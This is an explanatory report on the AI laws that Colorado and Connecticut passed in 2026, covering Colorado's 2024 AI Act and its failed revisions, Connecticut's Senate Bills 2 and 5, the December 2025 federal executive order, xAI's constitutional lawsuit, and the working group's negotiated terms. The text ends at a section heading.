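# The artificial intelligence laws Colorado and Connecticut passed in 2026

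## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and Connecticut's earlier attempts

In 2026 Colorado and Connecticut passed laws on how businesses may use artificial intelligence in their dealings with the public. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one on automated decisions, and added a separate law on chatbots. Connecticut, where two broader bills had failed, passed a single act covering hiring software, companion chatbots, AI-made content and several other matters. Both states' Democratic governors had worried publicly for two years about regulating AI too early, and their objections explain much of what the 2026 laws leave out.

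When Colorado and Connecticut began working on AI legislation, Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislatures had mostly dealt with one use at a time, such as faked sexual images. A "comprehensive" state AI law sets common duties for AI across many kinds of private business, including hiring, lending and housing. The term is slightly too broad, because such laws leave most AI alone and focus on systems that help make important decisions about people.

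They also split responsibility between the developer, which makes or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. When a hospital buys software that scores job applicants, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The company knows what data went into the scores, but only the hospital meets the applicants, and it usually can't see how the software works. So a legislature has to decide who must test the software, who must disclose its faults and to whom, and who pays if it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. In August 2025, a deal in Colorado collapsed over who pays.

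Rejecting women in this way would be algorithmic discrimination, the harm that the early bills were meant to prevent. The 2024 Act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines it as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that comes from using an AI system and puts people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. The word "impact" extends the definition to unequal results that nobody intended. For example, a model trained on a firm's past hires can mark down graduates of a women's college even though nobody entered sex as a factor.

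A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue businesses under consumer protection statutes that ban unfair or deceptive practices. If a legislature declares a breach of its AI law to be a deceptive practice, the attorney general can use the powers and penalties already in those statutes. A legislature can also create a private right of action, which lets the person affected sue. Businesses fear the number of possible plaintiffs, while consumer groups answer that one state office can bring only so many cases. The 2024 Act let only the attorney general enforce it and ruled out private suits under its own provisions. It left older claims intact, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under existing civil rights law, but not over a missing AI notice.

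### What the 2024 Act would have required

The Act's main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those with a significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor was anything an AI system generated that assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This definition was broad enough that it might have covered a score that a recruiter looked at and then overruled. The Act exempted calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other everyday software, but nearly all of these exemptions lapsed once the software became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, which was also what would have made it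 high-risk.

A developer would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It would also have had to give customers documentation on the system's intended and harmful uses, the type of data used to train it, its known limits and how the developer had tested it for bias, and to summarise on its website the high-risk systems it offered. If it learned that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

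Deployers owed the same reasonable care and had more to do. Each needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Each also had to complete an impact assessment, a written account of the system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and of what the deployer had done about those risks. The assessment had to be repeated every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Deployers also had to check every year that the system was not discriminating and, if it was, report this to the attorney general within 90 days.

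If a business had complied with these paperwork requirements, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A business could also have defended itself by showing that it had found a violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, had fixed it, and had otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

Under the Act, the hospital would have had to tell the job applicant before the decision that it was using a high-risk system, and describe the system and its purpose in plain language. If it turned the applicant down, it would have had to give the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed, what type of data the system had processed and where the data came from. The applicant could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, with a human reviewing the appeal if that was technically feasible.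 A separate rule would have required businesses to disclose that any system meant to interact with consumers was AI, whether or not it was high-risk, unless this was obvious.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk programme, the impact assessments and the website statement if they used the system as intended and did not train it on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care and provide the notices. Insurers already under Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. The act did not require anyone to disclose trade secrets. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the enforcement provisions were very weak and the small-business exemption far too broad. Scherer still thought the bill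 was about as good as he could hope for, given that it originated in model legislation from Workday, a company that sells human resources software. Workday said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

### Signed with reservations

Colorado and Connecticut were supposed to go first together. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the Denver Democrat behind Colorado's Act, had worked with the Connecticut state senator James Maroney on identical bills that other states or Congress could copy, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. As the Colorado bill neared its last votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez continued with his bill, although Governor Jared Polis's administration was among those asking him to settle for a task force.

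Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 and attached a letter objecting to its "complex compliance regime" and to a patchwork of state rules that could slow innovation. His more fundamental objection was that discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct, whereas the Act regulated results "regardless of intent" (quoted in Kiowa County Press, *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*). The law firm Littler (2024) took him to mean that a business could be liable for negligence without having intended to discriminate. Polis's account of the older law was only partly right. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, federal employment law has also reached hiring practices that screen out a protected group without a good business reason, whatever the employer intended. The Act's definition of discrimination also covered only "unlawful"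 treatment or impact. Its real novelty was arguably the duty to look for discrimination in advance.

The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. But within a month, Attorney General Phil Weiser joined Polis and Rodriguez in publicly promising to revise the Act. Colorado Politics (2024) reported that they planned to narrow its definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones, shift the burden from small deployers to developers, and replace advance disclosure with ordinary enforcement after the fact.

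### Two failed revisions and a delay

The first attempt, Senate Bill 25-318, came very late in the 2025 session. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the bill as introduced, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, it would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the developer's duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general. It would also have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law and exempted some new, small developers from disclosure duties. People could no longer have appealed when a favourable decision for one person necessarily meant a refusal for another, such as when a job had gone to someone else.

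Even so, none of the nine witnesses at the 5 May committee hearing supported the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The Colorado Technology Association opposed it and wanted more time. The bankers' association objected that banks would have to send a notice every time they declined a card payment because they suspected fraud. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the AFL-CIO union federation, was neutral but exasperated. "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted," she said, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Rodriguez himself moved to shelve the bill, and the committee agreed by 5 votes to 2. The same day, Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats asked the legislature to delay the Act until January 2027, but the session had only two days left, which was too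 little time to pass a delay.

Polis put the Act back on the legislature's agenda in August 2025, when he called a special session mainly to close a $750 million state budget shortfall. On Sunday evening, 24 August, consumer advocates, unions and part of the tech industry seemed to have a deal to rewrite the Act. By Monday morning the deal was failing, mainly over liability, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The proposal would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025), so a software company would have borne part of the cost of harm to people it never dealt with. Rodriguez blamed big technology companies for the deal's failure. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful" and thanked him for dropping the rewrite.

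The final version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) delayed the Act's duties from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 but did not change them. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), it passed the House 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3, and nearly all the opponents were Democrats who did not want to wait. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the rewrite with Rodriguez, took her name off the bill in protest. Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What’s Ahead* (2025).

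### Connecticut's Senate Bill 2

Maroney's first version, Senate Bill 2 of 2024, passed the Connecticut Senate on 24 April by 24 votes to 12, with every Republican against. Like Colorado's act, it would have required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, starting on 1 July 2025. It also included penalties for deceptive deepfakes, which are realistic faked videos of real people. LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also lists AI training in workforce programmes and an online "Citizens AI Academy". Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reports that Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, Google had moved from opposed to neutral, and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,000 companies, opposed it.

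Governor Ned Lamont thought the bill was premature and that regulation should be left to Congress or to a group of states acting together. House Speaker Matt Ritter, caught between the governor and a senator he admired, suggested he might call a vote unless the administration explicitly threatened a veto. Lamont then told reporters he would veto the bill. It died without a House vote when the session ended on 8 May, as CBIA, the state's main business lobby, reported in *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024).

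Lamont's fears included Connecticut becoming an outlier, Newsday (2024) reported. His veto threat helped leave Colorado as the outlier. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and at the May hearing in Denver the head of the Colorado Technology Association argued that Colorado was still the only state with such a law.

Maroney tried again in 2025, also as Senate Bill 2. The early text required annual impact assessments and steps against algorithmic discrimination. To win over the governor, senators removed both requirements shortly before the vote, leaving mainly a duty on companies to disclose their use of AI, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*. Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted for the reduced bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it", according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations;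 Gov. Lamont might veto them*. Despite the cuts, Lamont again threatened a veto and Ritter again declined to call a vote. The governor's innovation chief, Dan O'Keefe, argued that a state with 1% of the country's population should not be among the first few to regulate AI, an objection that removing provisions could not resolve.

Smaller pieces passed that year in other bills. A privacy law, Senate Bill 1295, gave people the right to opt out of having automated systems use their personal data for significant decisions about housing, insurance, health care, education, criminal justice or jobs, and the right to question such decisions. Another measure made it a crime to share faked sexual images of a person without consent.

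Connecticut took that approach further in 2026. Senate Bill 5 combines separate rules for particular uses rather than setting a single framework for high-risk AI, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains, and this time Lamont signed the bill. Colorado faced a 30 June deadline, President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and a lawsuit from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its legislature dropped the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. The legislature kept disclosure, correction of data and human review in a new form.

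The three laws of 2026 are:

- **ADMT Act** (Colorado, SB 26-189): signed on 14 May 2026; covers automated decisions about people made from 1 January 2027.
- **Chatbot Safety Act** (Colorado, HB 26-1263): passed in 2026; sets rules for chatbots from 1 January 2027.
- **Public Act 26-15** (Connecticut, SB 5): passed in 2026; covers hiring tools, AI companions, frontier developers, AI-made content and more, in stages from October 2026 to January 2028.

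## The federal order against state AI laws and xAI's lawsuit

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a little over six months before Colorado's 2024 Act was due to take effect. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, Trump complained that fifty different sets of state AI rules are hard for companies to follow, particularly start-ups, that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate business outside their own borders.

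Colorado is the only state the order names. Trump wrote that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. His reasoning seems to be that if a lender's model correctly predicts that one group defaults more often than another, a law against unequal results pushes the developer to make the predictions less accurate. That could happen, but the argument depends on the original predictions being right, and a model trained on biased records may get people wrong. The 2024 Act also covered only unlawful results, not all unequal ones.

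### What federal agencies had to do

The order gave the US attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department team whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It lists possible grounds, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should challenge. The list had to include at least laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may violate the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment, by forcing companies to disclose information. The 2026 laws in Colorado and Connecticut rely heavily on disclosure, so they are more likely to fall into the second category than the first.

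States on the list could lose some of their funding from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, which pays states to extend high-speed internet. As far as federal law allows, the order makes them ineligible for the part of that money not spent on building networks. Other agencies had to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could attach a similar condition. A state would then have to show that it had no conflicting AI law, or sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant.

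The order also assigns tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. On this theory, a company that adjusts its model's answers to satisfy Colorado is deceiving its customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to wait for the Commerce list and then consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones. Congress probably never gave the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, any power over AI models.

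Two months after Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, the administration still cited the ban as an example in a July 2026 federal proposal on ideology in state AI laws, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Trump also told two advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. Under the order, the bill must not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could still list one. The child safety exception suggests that the White House wants to avoid a fight over the chatbot rules in Colorado and Connecticut, but it does not legally protect them.

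### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause provides that the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it binds states only to the extent that a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order.

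Federal agencies can override state law by regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given them. The FTC's policy statement would be the commission's reading of its own statute, not a regulation, and a court could reject it. The Supreme Court has held since 1981 that states must be able to see the conditions on federal money clearly when they accept it, so conditions that an agency adds to the grants later are open to challenge.

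The order is written with this in mind. The task force has to persuade a judge, the funding cuts go only as far as existing law permits, and the permanent solution is a federal statute. Until one passes, the order mostly serves to pressure states, since a state that passes an AI law risks being sued and losing some of its grants.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress has so far not passed a statute that preempts, or overrides, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg links to the December 2025 order.

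On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page Great American AI Act would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

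This draft's effect on Colorado and Connecticut would depend on whether their rules govern developing AI or using it. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as covering state laws on AI development. Connecticut's rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, appear vulnerable to the freeze. A rule that a hospital must tell job applicants about its screening software looks much safer, since it concerns how the hospital uses a finished product.

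A Senate draft that became public in September seems to go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. By then members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none had produced a national standard by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

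### xAI's six claims

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026. The 75-page filing, xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), contains six constitutional claims against the 2024 Act. To show that the Act applied to it, xAI argued that Grok was a high-risk system because recruiters, mortgage brokers and health-care providers can use it in important decisions. Each violation could have cost $20,000. The company accepted that it was a developer and not a deployer, so it challenged only the developer's duties.

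Colorado had not answered these claims in court as of 16 November 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Weiser's answer was due on 12 June, but the parties suspended all deadlines before then. The replies considered here therefore come from the statute and earlier cases, and the state's lawyers might choose others. Weiser had called the Act "really problematic" in August 2025, and xAI quoted this against him.

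xAI's longest claim is about free speech. The company argued that choosing Grok's training data and tuning its answers are editorial decisions, like designing a video game or ranking posts on a social network, both of which the Supreme Court has treated as expression. It said that taking reasonable care against discrimination would require it to retrain or filter Grok, changing answers that people have a right to receive unaltered. It also argued that the Act singled out speech by subject, since it covered hiring and lending but not protein folding. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The state would have to prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive rule would serve it.

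xAI also accused Colorado of favouring a viewpoint. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out the use of a system for the sole purpose of widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The company read this as permission for the kind of discrimination Colorado likes. That stretches the text. To widen a pool is to get more people to apply, for instance by advertising a job at more colleges, and it doesn't obviously include preferring some of them afterwards. It is also hard to see how a general-purpose chatbot could have this as its sole purpose.

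Colorado's best reply to the whole claim would probably be that the Act regulated decisions and affected speech only incidentally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. A score that a recruiter uses to decide whom to reject is fairly close to that example. A long written answer from Grok is less close, and no court has settled where the line between the two falls.

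xAI was on firmer ground when it attacked the Act's breadth. The test for a substantial factor was so loose that a judge who had Grok put clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades into a spreadsheet might have been using a high-risk system. But one of its supporting arguments undercuts another. To show that Colorado had less restrictive options, xAI pointed out that civil rights statutes already prohibit intentional discrimination. Later, to show that the Act would bring little benefit, it argued that the same statutes already prohibit discriminatory outcomes. If they do, then the Act's concern with outcomes was not the radical step that xAI described in its speech claim.

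The second claim concerns forced disclosure. Courts often treat an order to publish something as harshly as an order not to, but *Zauderer* (1985) made an exception for factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech. xAI argued that the exception did not apply because its documentation on bias would not be advertising, and writing it would require the company to adopt Colorado's disputed idea of discrimination. This argument has some merit, because a developer would have had to describe its "risks of algorithmic discrimination" in the state's terms. xAI also argued that the state had no need to demand such material because laboratories already publish it. It cited Anthropic's study of its Claude 2 model, which found some bias in favour of women and non-white people. But if companies already publish this material voluntarily, doing so can't be much of a burden.

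Two claims rest on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states and which courts read as limiting how states may regulate that trade. xAI first argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. If a resident visited an out-of-state clinic and the clinic used Grok in a medical decision, Colorado law would apply. The drafting is odd in this respect, but the Supreme Court narrowed the underlying doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). xAI relied on a footnote in that case about laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. But the Act applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI has customers there.

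Under the other Commerce Clause claim, a court weighs a law's burden on interstate trade against its benefits and strikes the law down if the burden is "clearly excessive". xAI argued that it would have to retrain Grok for the whole country, and that the Act had very little benefit because the legislature had made no findings that AI was causing discrimination. It also quoted Trump's December 2025 order, which criticized the Act, on the dangers of state regulation.

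xAI's fifth claim was that the Act was too vague to follow. It asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, how general a "general statement" may be, and whether one customer's complaint is a "credible report". Worse, in its view, the attorney general would both write the rules and enforce them. Some of these questions are fair, but courts have applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases for well over a century, and the rules could have answered others.

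### The Justice Department joins on equal protection

Finally, xAI claimed that the Act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that Colorado offered a choice between building a neutral model, which would risk liability for any unequal result, and building one that favours certain groups, which the diversity exemption would protect. This claim also depends on reading the exemption broadly.

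xAI's equal protection claim brought in the federal government. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to intervene. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as publicly important, which may be why the department did not take up xAI's speech and commerce claims. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the administration's first move in court to limit state power over AI.

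The department objected to the diversity exemption, as xAI had, but it also attacked the duty to prevent unintended unequal effects. It argued that deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This argument is much broader than xAI's, because the same reasoning could threaten the *Griggs* rule on unintended effects in hiring. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this rule and equal protection would eventually come into conflict. Because of Colorado's repeal, they probably won't do so in this case.

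### What stopped enforcement

The court record shows that xAI and Weiser agreed to pause enforcement of the Act, and that a judge made the agreement binding on 27 April 2026. Some accounts instead describe a restraining order, and others only a promise by Weiser not to enforce the Act. xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion on 24 April to suspend the case and pause enforcement, and the United States filed a revised version for all three parties the same day. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026) granted the revised version in *Minute Order* because a pause would save the parties money and harm nobody. He did not find that xAI was likely to win, which a restraining order would have required.

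The terms restrict more than enforcement against xAI. The attorney general may not begin enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case proceeds. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the Act. The pause covers the 2024 Act and any law "replacing or amending" it from the same legislative session.

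The ADMT Act fits that description. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals and reenacts the part of the state code that contained the 2024 Act, and the legislature passed it about two weeks after the order. It is less clear whether the Chatbot Safety Act fits. The attorney general's office describes it as an amendment to "section 17", apparently meaning the same part of the code, but it covers a different subject.

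### Whether the case could delay the new law

xAI's complaint still attacks only the repealed 2024 Act, so a court would normally have nothing left to decide. But none of the parties had asked for a dismissal by mid-November, and xAI had filed neither an amended complaint nor a request for an injunction. The only docket entries since April recorded a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October. So the lawsuit does not yet challenge the ADMT Act, although the pause that came out of it already protects businesses from enforcement of that Act.

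The ADMT Act still applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, because the judge did not move the date. In effect, he postponed the risk of punishment. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October, and the office must adopt final rules before 1 January. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the pause was still in force as the hearing approached. If the office adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI has until 28 January to file its request. The state must then respond and the judge must rule, with no deadline for the ruling, and the 14 days are added to that time.

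The attorney general would therefore be unable to act on violations for at least several weeks of 2027, and quite possibly months. The office could not pursue violations from that period later either, because the order protects them based on when they occurred. If xAI never files, which the order doesn't provide for, there would be no ruling to start the 14 days, and someone would have to ask the court to lift the pause. Weiser's successor takes office in January and inherits the order, because xAI sued the attorney general in an official capacity. The order does not bind private plaintiffs.

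An injunction might protect fewer companies than the pause does. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. If xAI wins an injunction, Colorado might still be able to enforce the Act against everyone else, unless the Justice Department obtains a broader one.

Getting an injunction could also be difficult. xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over its ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction in September because the company had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. In Colorado, xAI has a court-approved timetable, so the state would struggle to argue that the company waited too long, but xAI would still have to show irreparable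 harm.

### Which arguments still work

The removal of the duty of care eliminated most of what xAI complained about. Developers no longer have to retrain their models to satisfy Colorado, so little now supports the claim that the state is rewriting Grok's answers. The diversity exemption also no longer has a duty to exempt anyone from, which probably ends the equal protection claim. Without such a claim, the Justice Department would lose its basis for joining the lawsuit.

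The disclosure claim deserves the most attention, because the new Act still requires businesses to provide information and xAI considers even purely factual statements compelled speech. But a notice that software helped reject someone's application states a fact about a transaction and involves no theory of what discrimination is. Federal law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and a ruling that made notices of this kind unconstitutional would endanger those rules too. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI has already failed to get an injunction against a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and has appealed.

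xAI may not be the right company to bring this claim anyway. The duties to notify people and to review decisions fall mainly on deployers, and xAI told the court that it was not one. It could challenge the documents that developers must give their customers, but an employer or a lender would be better placed to attack the rest.

The law could face a new vagueness claim, since businesses will want to know when software "materially influences" a decision. The final rules may clarify that, which is a good reason for the court to wait for them. The Commerce Clause claims are weaker than before, because sending notices costs far less than retraining a model for the whole country.

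No federal lawsuit against Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 was known by early December 2026, and the December 2025 order does not mention the state. But Connecticut passed its law after the order, and the law's disclosure rules for frontier developers apply directly to companies like xAI.

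## How the two laws were negotiated and who lobbied

A working group that Governor Polis had assembled published a draft of Colorado's new law on 17 March 2026, about three weeks before xAI sued, and the bill that legislators passed in May follows that draft closely. The lawsuit may have made legislators keener to finish, but it came too late to influence much of the text. Trump's December 2025 order could have had more effect, since he signed it while the group was still meeting.

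### The governor's working group

Polis convened the group in October 2025, two months after the special session failed to produce a rewrite. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended that he do so, according to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). An earlier task force had debated in public without reaching agreement. The new group met in private, and its business and technology representatives often clashed with unions and civil rights organisations, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

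The chamber's president, Loren Furman, was a member. The Colorado Technology Association and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative also took part. Roger Gose, who directs technology for a school district in Garfield County, represented the state's school executives. The governor's office also listed hospitals among the groups represented, according to MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor’s Support*.

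The go-betweens were Adam Burrows, a partner at the venture capital firm Range Ventures, and Sam Gilman, who works for the Community Economic Defense Project, an advocacy group. Burrows recalled being "pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided", according to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). Berrick Abramson, a consultant, ran the meetings.

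The group met in private, so it is hard to know who conceded what. The evidence is mostly the text and what participants said later, and people tend to describe a deal they have just signed as balanced.

### What the two sides traded

The August 2025 deal had failed over liability, which was again the hardest issue. Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president closely involved in the negotiations, said consumer and business groups had been "so far apart" on it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026). Under the failed deal, a job applicant who won a discrimination case over a hospital's screening software might have collected the whole award from the software company.

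The working group decided instead that a court would divide the fault between the hospital and the software's developer according to how responsible each was. The developer would not be at fault if the hospital had used the software in a way the developer never intended, marketed or agreed to.

This mostly favored developers, but consumer groups won an explicit statement in the bill that developers as well as deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Legislators wrote those laws with employers, landlords and similar businesses in mind, so a software company might otherwise have argued that they didn't apply to it.

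Businesses also won on enforcement. The draft let only the attorney general enforce the new duties and created no private right of action. Furman was particularly happy about this and about the liability rule. The draft also gave businesses a 90-day cure period, which the 2024 Act did not have. If a business fixed a violation in that time, the attorney general could not seek civil penalties but could still ask a court to prevent future violations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes An Updated Framework* (2026).

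In return, people kept the right to know that software had helped make a decision about them, to correct wrong data and to ask for a human review. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Rodriguez had told the governor's office that notice and correction were his priorities. But the new law requires deployers to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives them more room to refuse than the 2024 Act's test of technical feasibility.

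Burrows called the removal of the compliance and reporting requirements a huge win for both businesses and consumers. The claim about consumers is doubtful. An applicant can learn from a notice that software counted against her, but not that the same software turns down women more often than men. Deployers would have had to look for that pattern in the impact assessments, and now no one has to. Rodriguez responds that the risk of discrimination lawsuits will still push companies to test their products before selling them. That risk depends on rejected applicants finding enough evidence to sue, which is harder without the assessments.

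The table compares the main duties in the 2024 Act with those in the ADMT Act.

| Result | 2024 Act | ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No equivalent, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Dropped | Risk management programme and impact assessments | No equivalent |
| Dropped | Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | No equivalent |
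| Dropped | Website statements about high-risk systems | No equivalent |
| Kept, but narrower | Developer's documents for customers, including bias testing | Documents on uses, training data, limits and human review |
| Kept, but easier | Notice before a decision | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Kept, but changed | Principal reasons for an adverse decision | Plain-language account of the decision and the system's role within 30 days, with more on request |
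| Kept | Correction of wrong personal data | Correction of wrong personal data |
| Kept, but weaker | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable |
| Added | No such duty | Direct notice to deployers of important updates |
| Added | No cure period | 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

### Separate terms for schools, hospitals and banks

Much of the opposition to the 2024 Act came from organisations that buy software, and the group dealt with several of them one by one. Gose said small and medium-sized school districts did not have the money or staff to comply with the old law. Under the new one, they can give notices and handle corrections through their existing procedures under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law on student records. Gose called the draft "significantly better than SB 205".

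Hospitals did even better, because the bill excuses organisations covered by the federal health privacy law from nearly all the new duties towards patients. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with their other notices. They owe a fuller explanation only if a system helps decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance. The exemption does not cover hiring, so a hospital that screens job applicants with software still has to follow the main rules. For decisions about patients, the bill's text suggests that the new law reaches less far into health care than the old one, although the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as reaching further.

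Goodwin makes the same observation about financial services, where it fits better. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new bill drops the 2024 Act's limited exemptions for various federally regulated businesses. But banks got two useful concessions. A lender that already has to explain a credit refusal under federal law can send a single notice if it also contains what Colorado requires. The bill also excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision, which answers the bankers' May 2025 complaint about declined card payments.

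Insurers kept roughly the treatment they already had. Those already subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms count as complying with the bill in their insurance business, but not in hiring. The bill also lets the state's insurance commissioner write new rules on what insurers tell customers.

### From draft to bill

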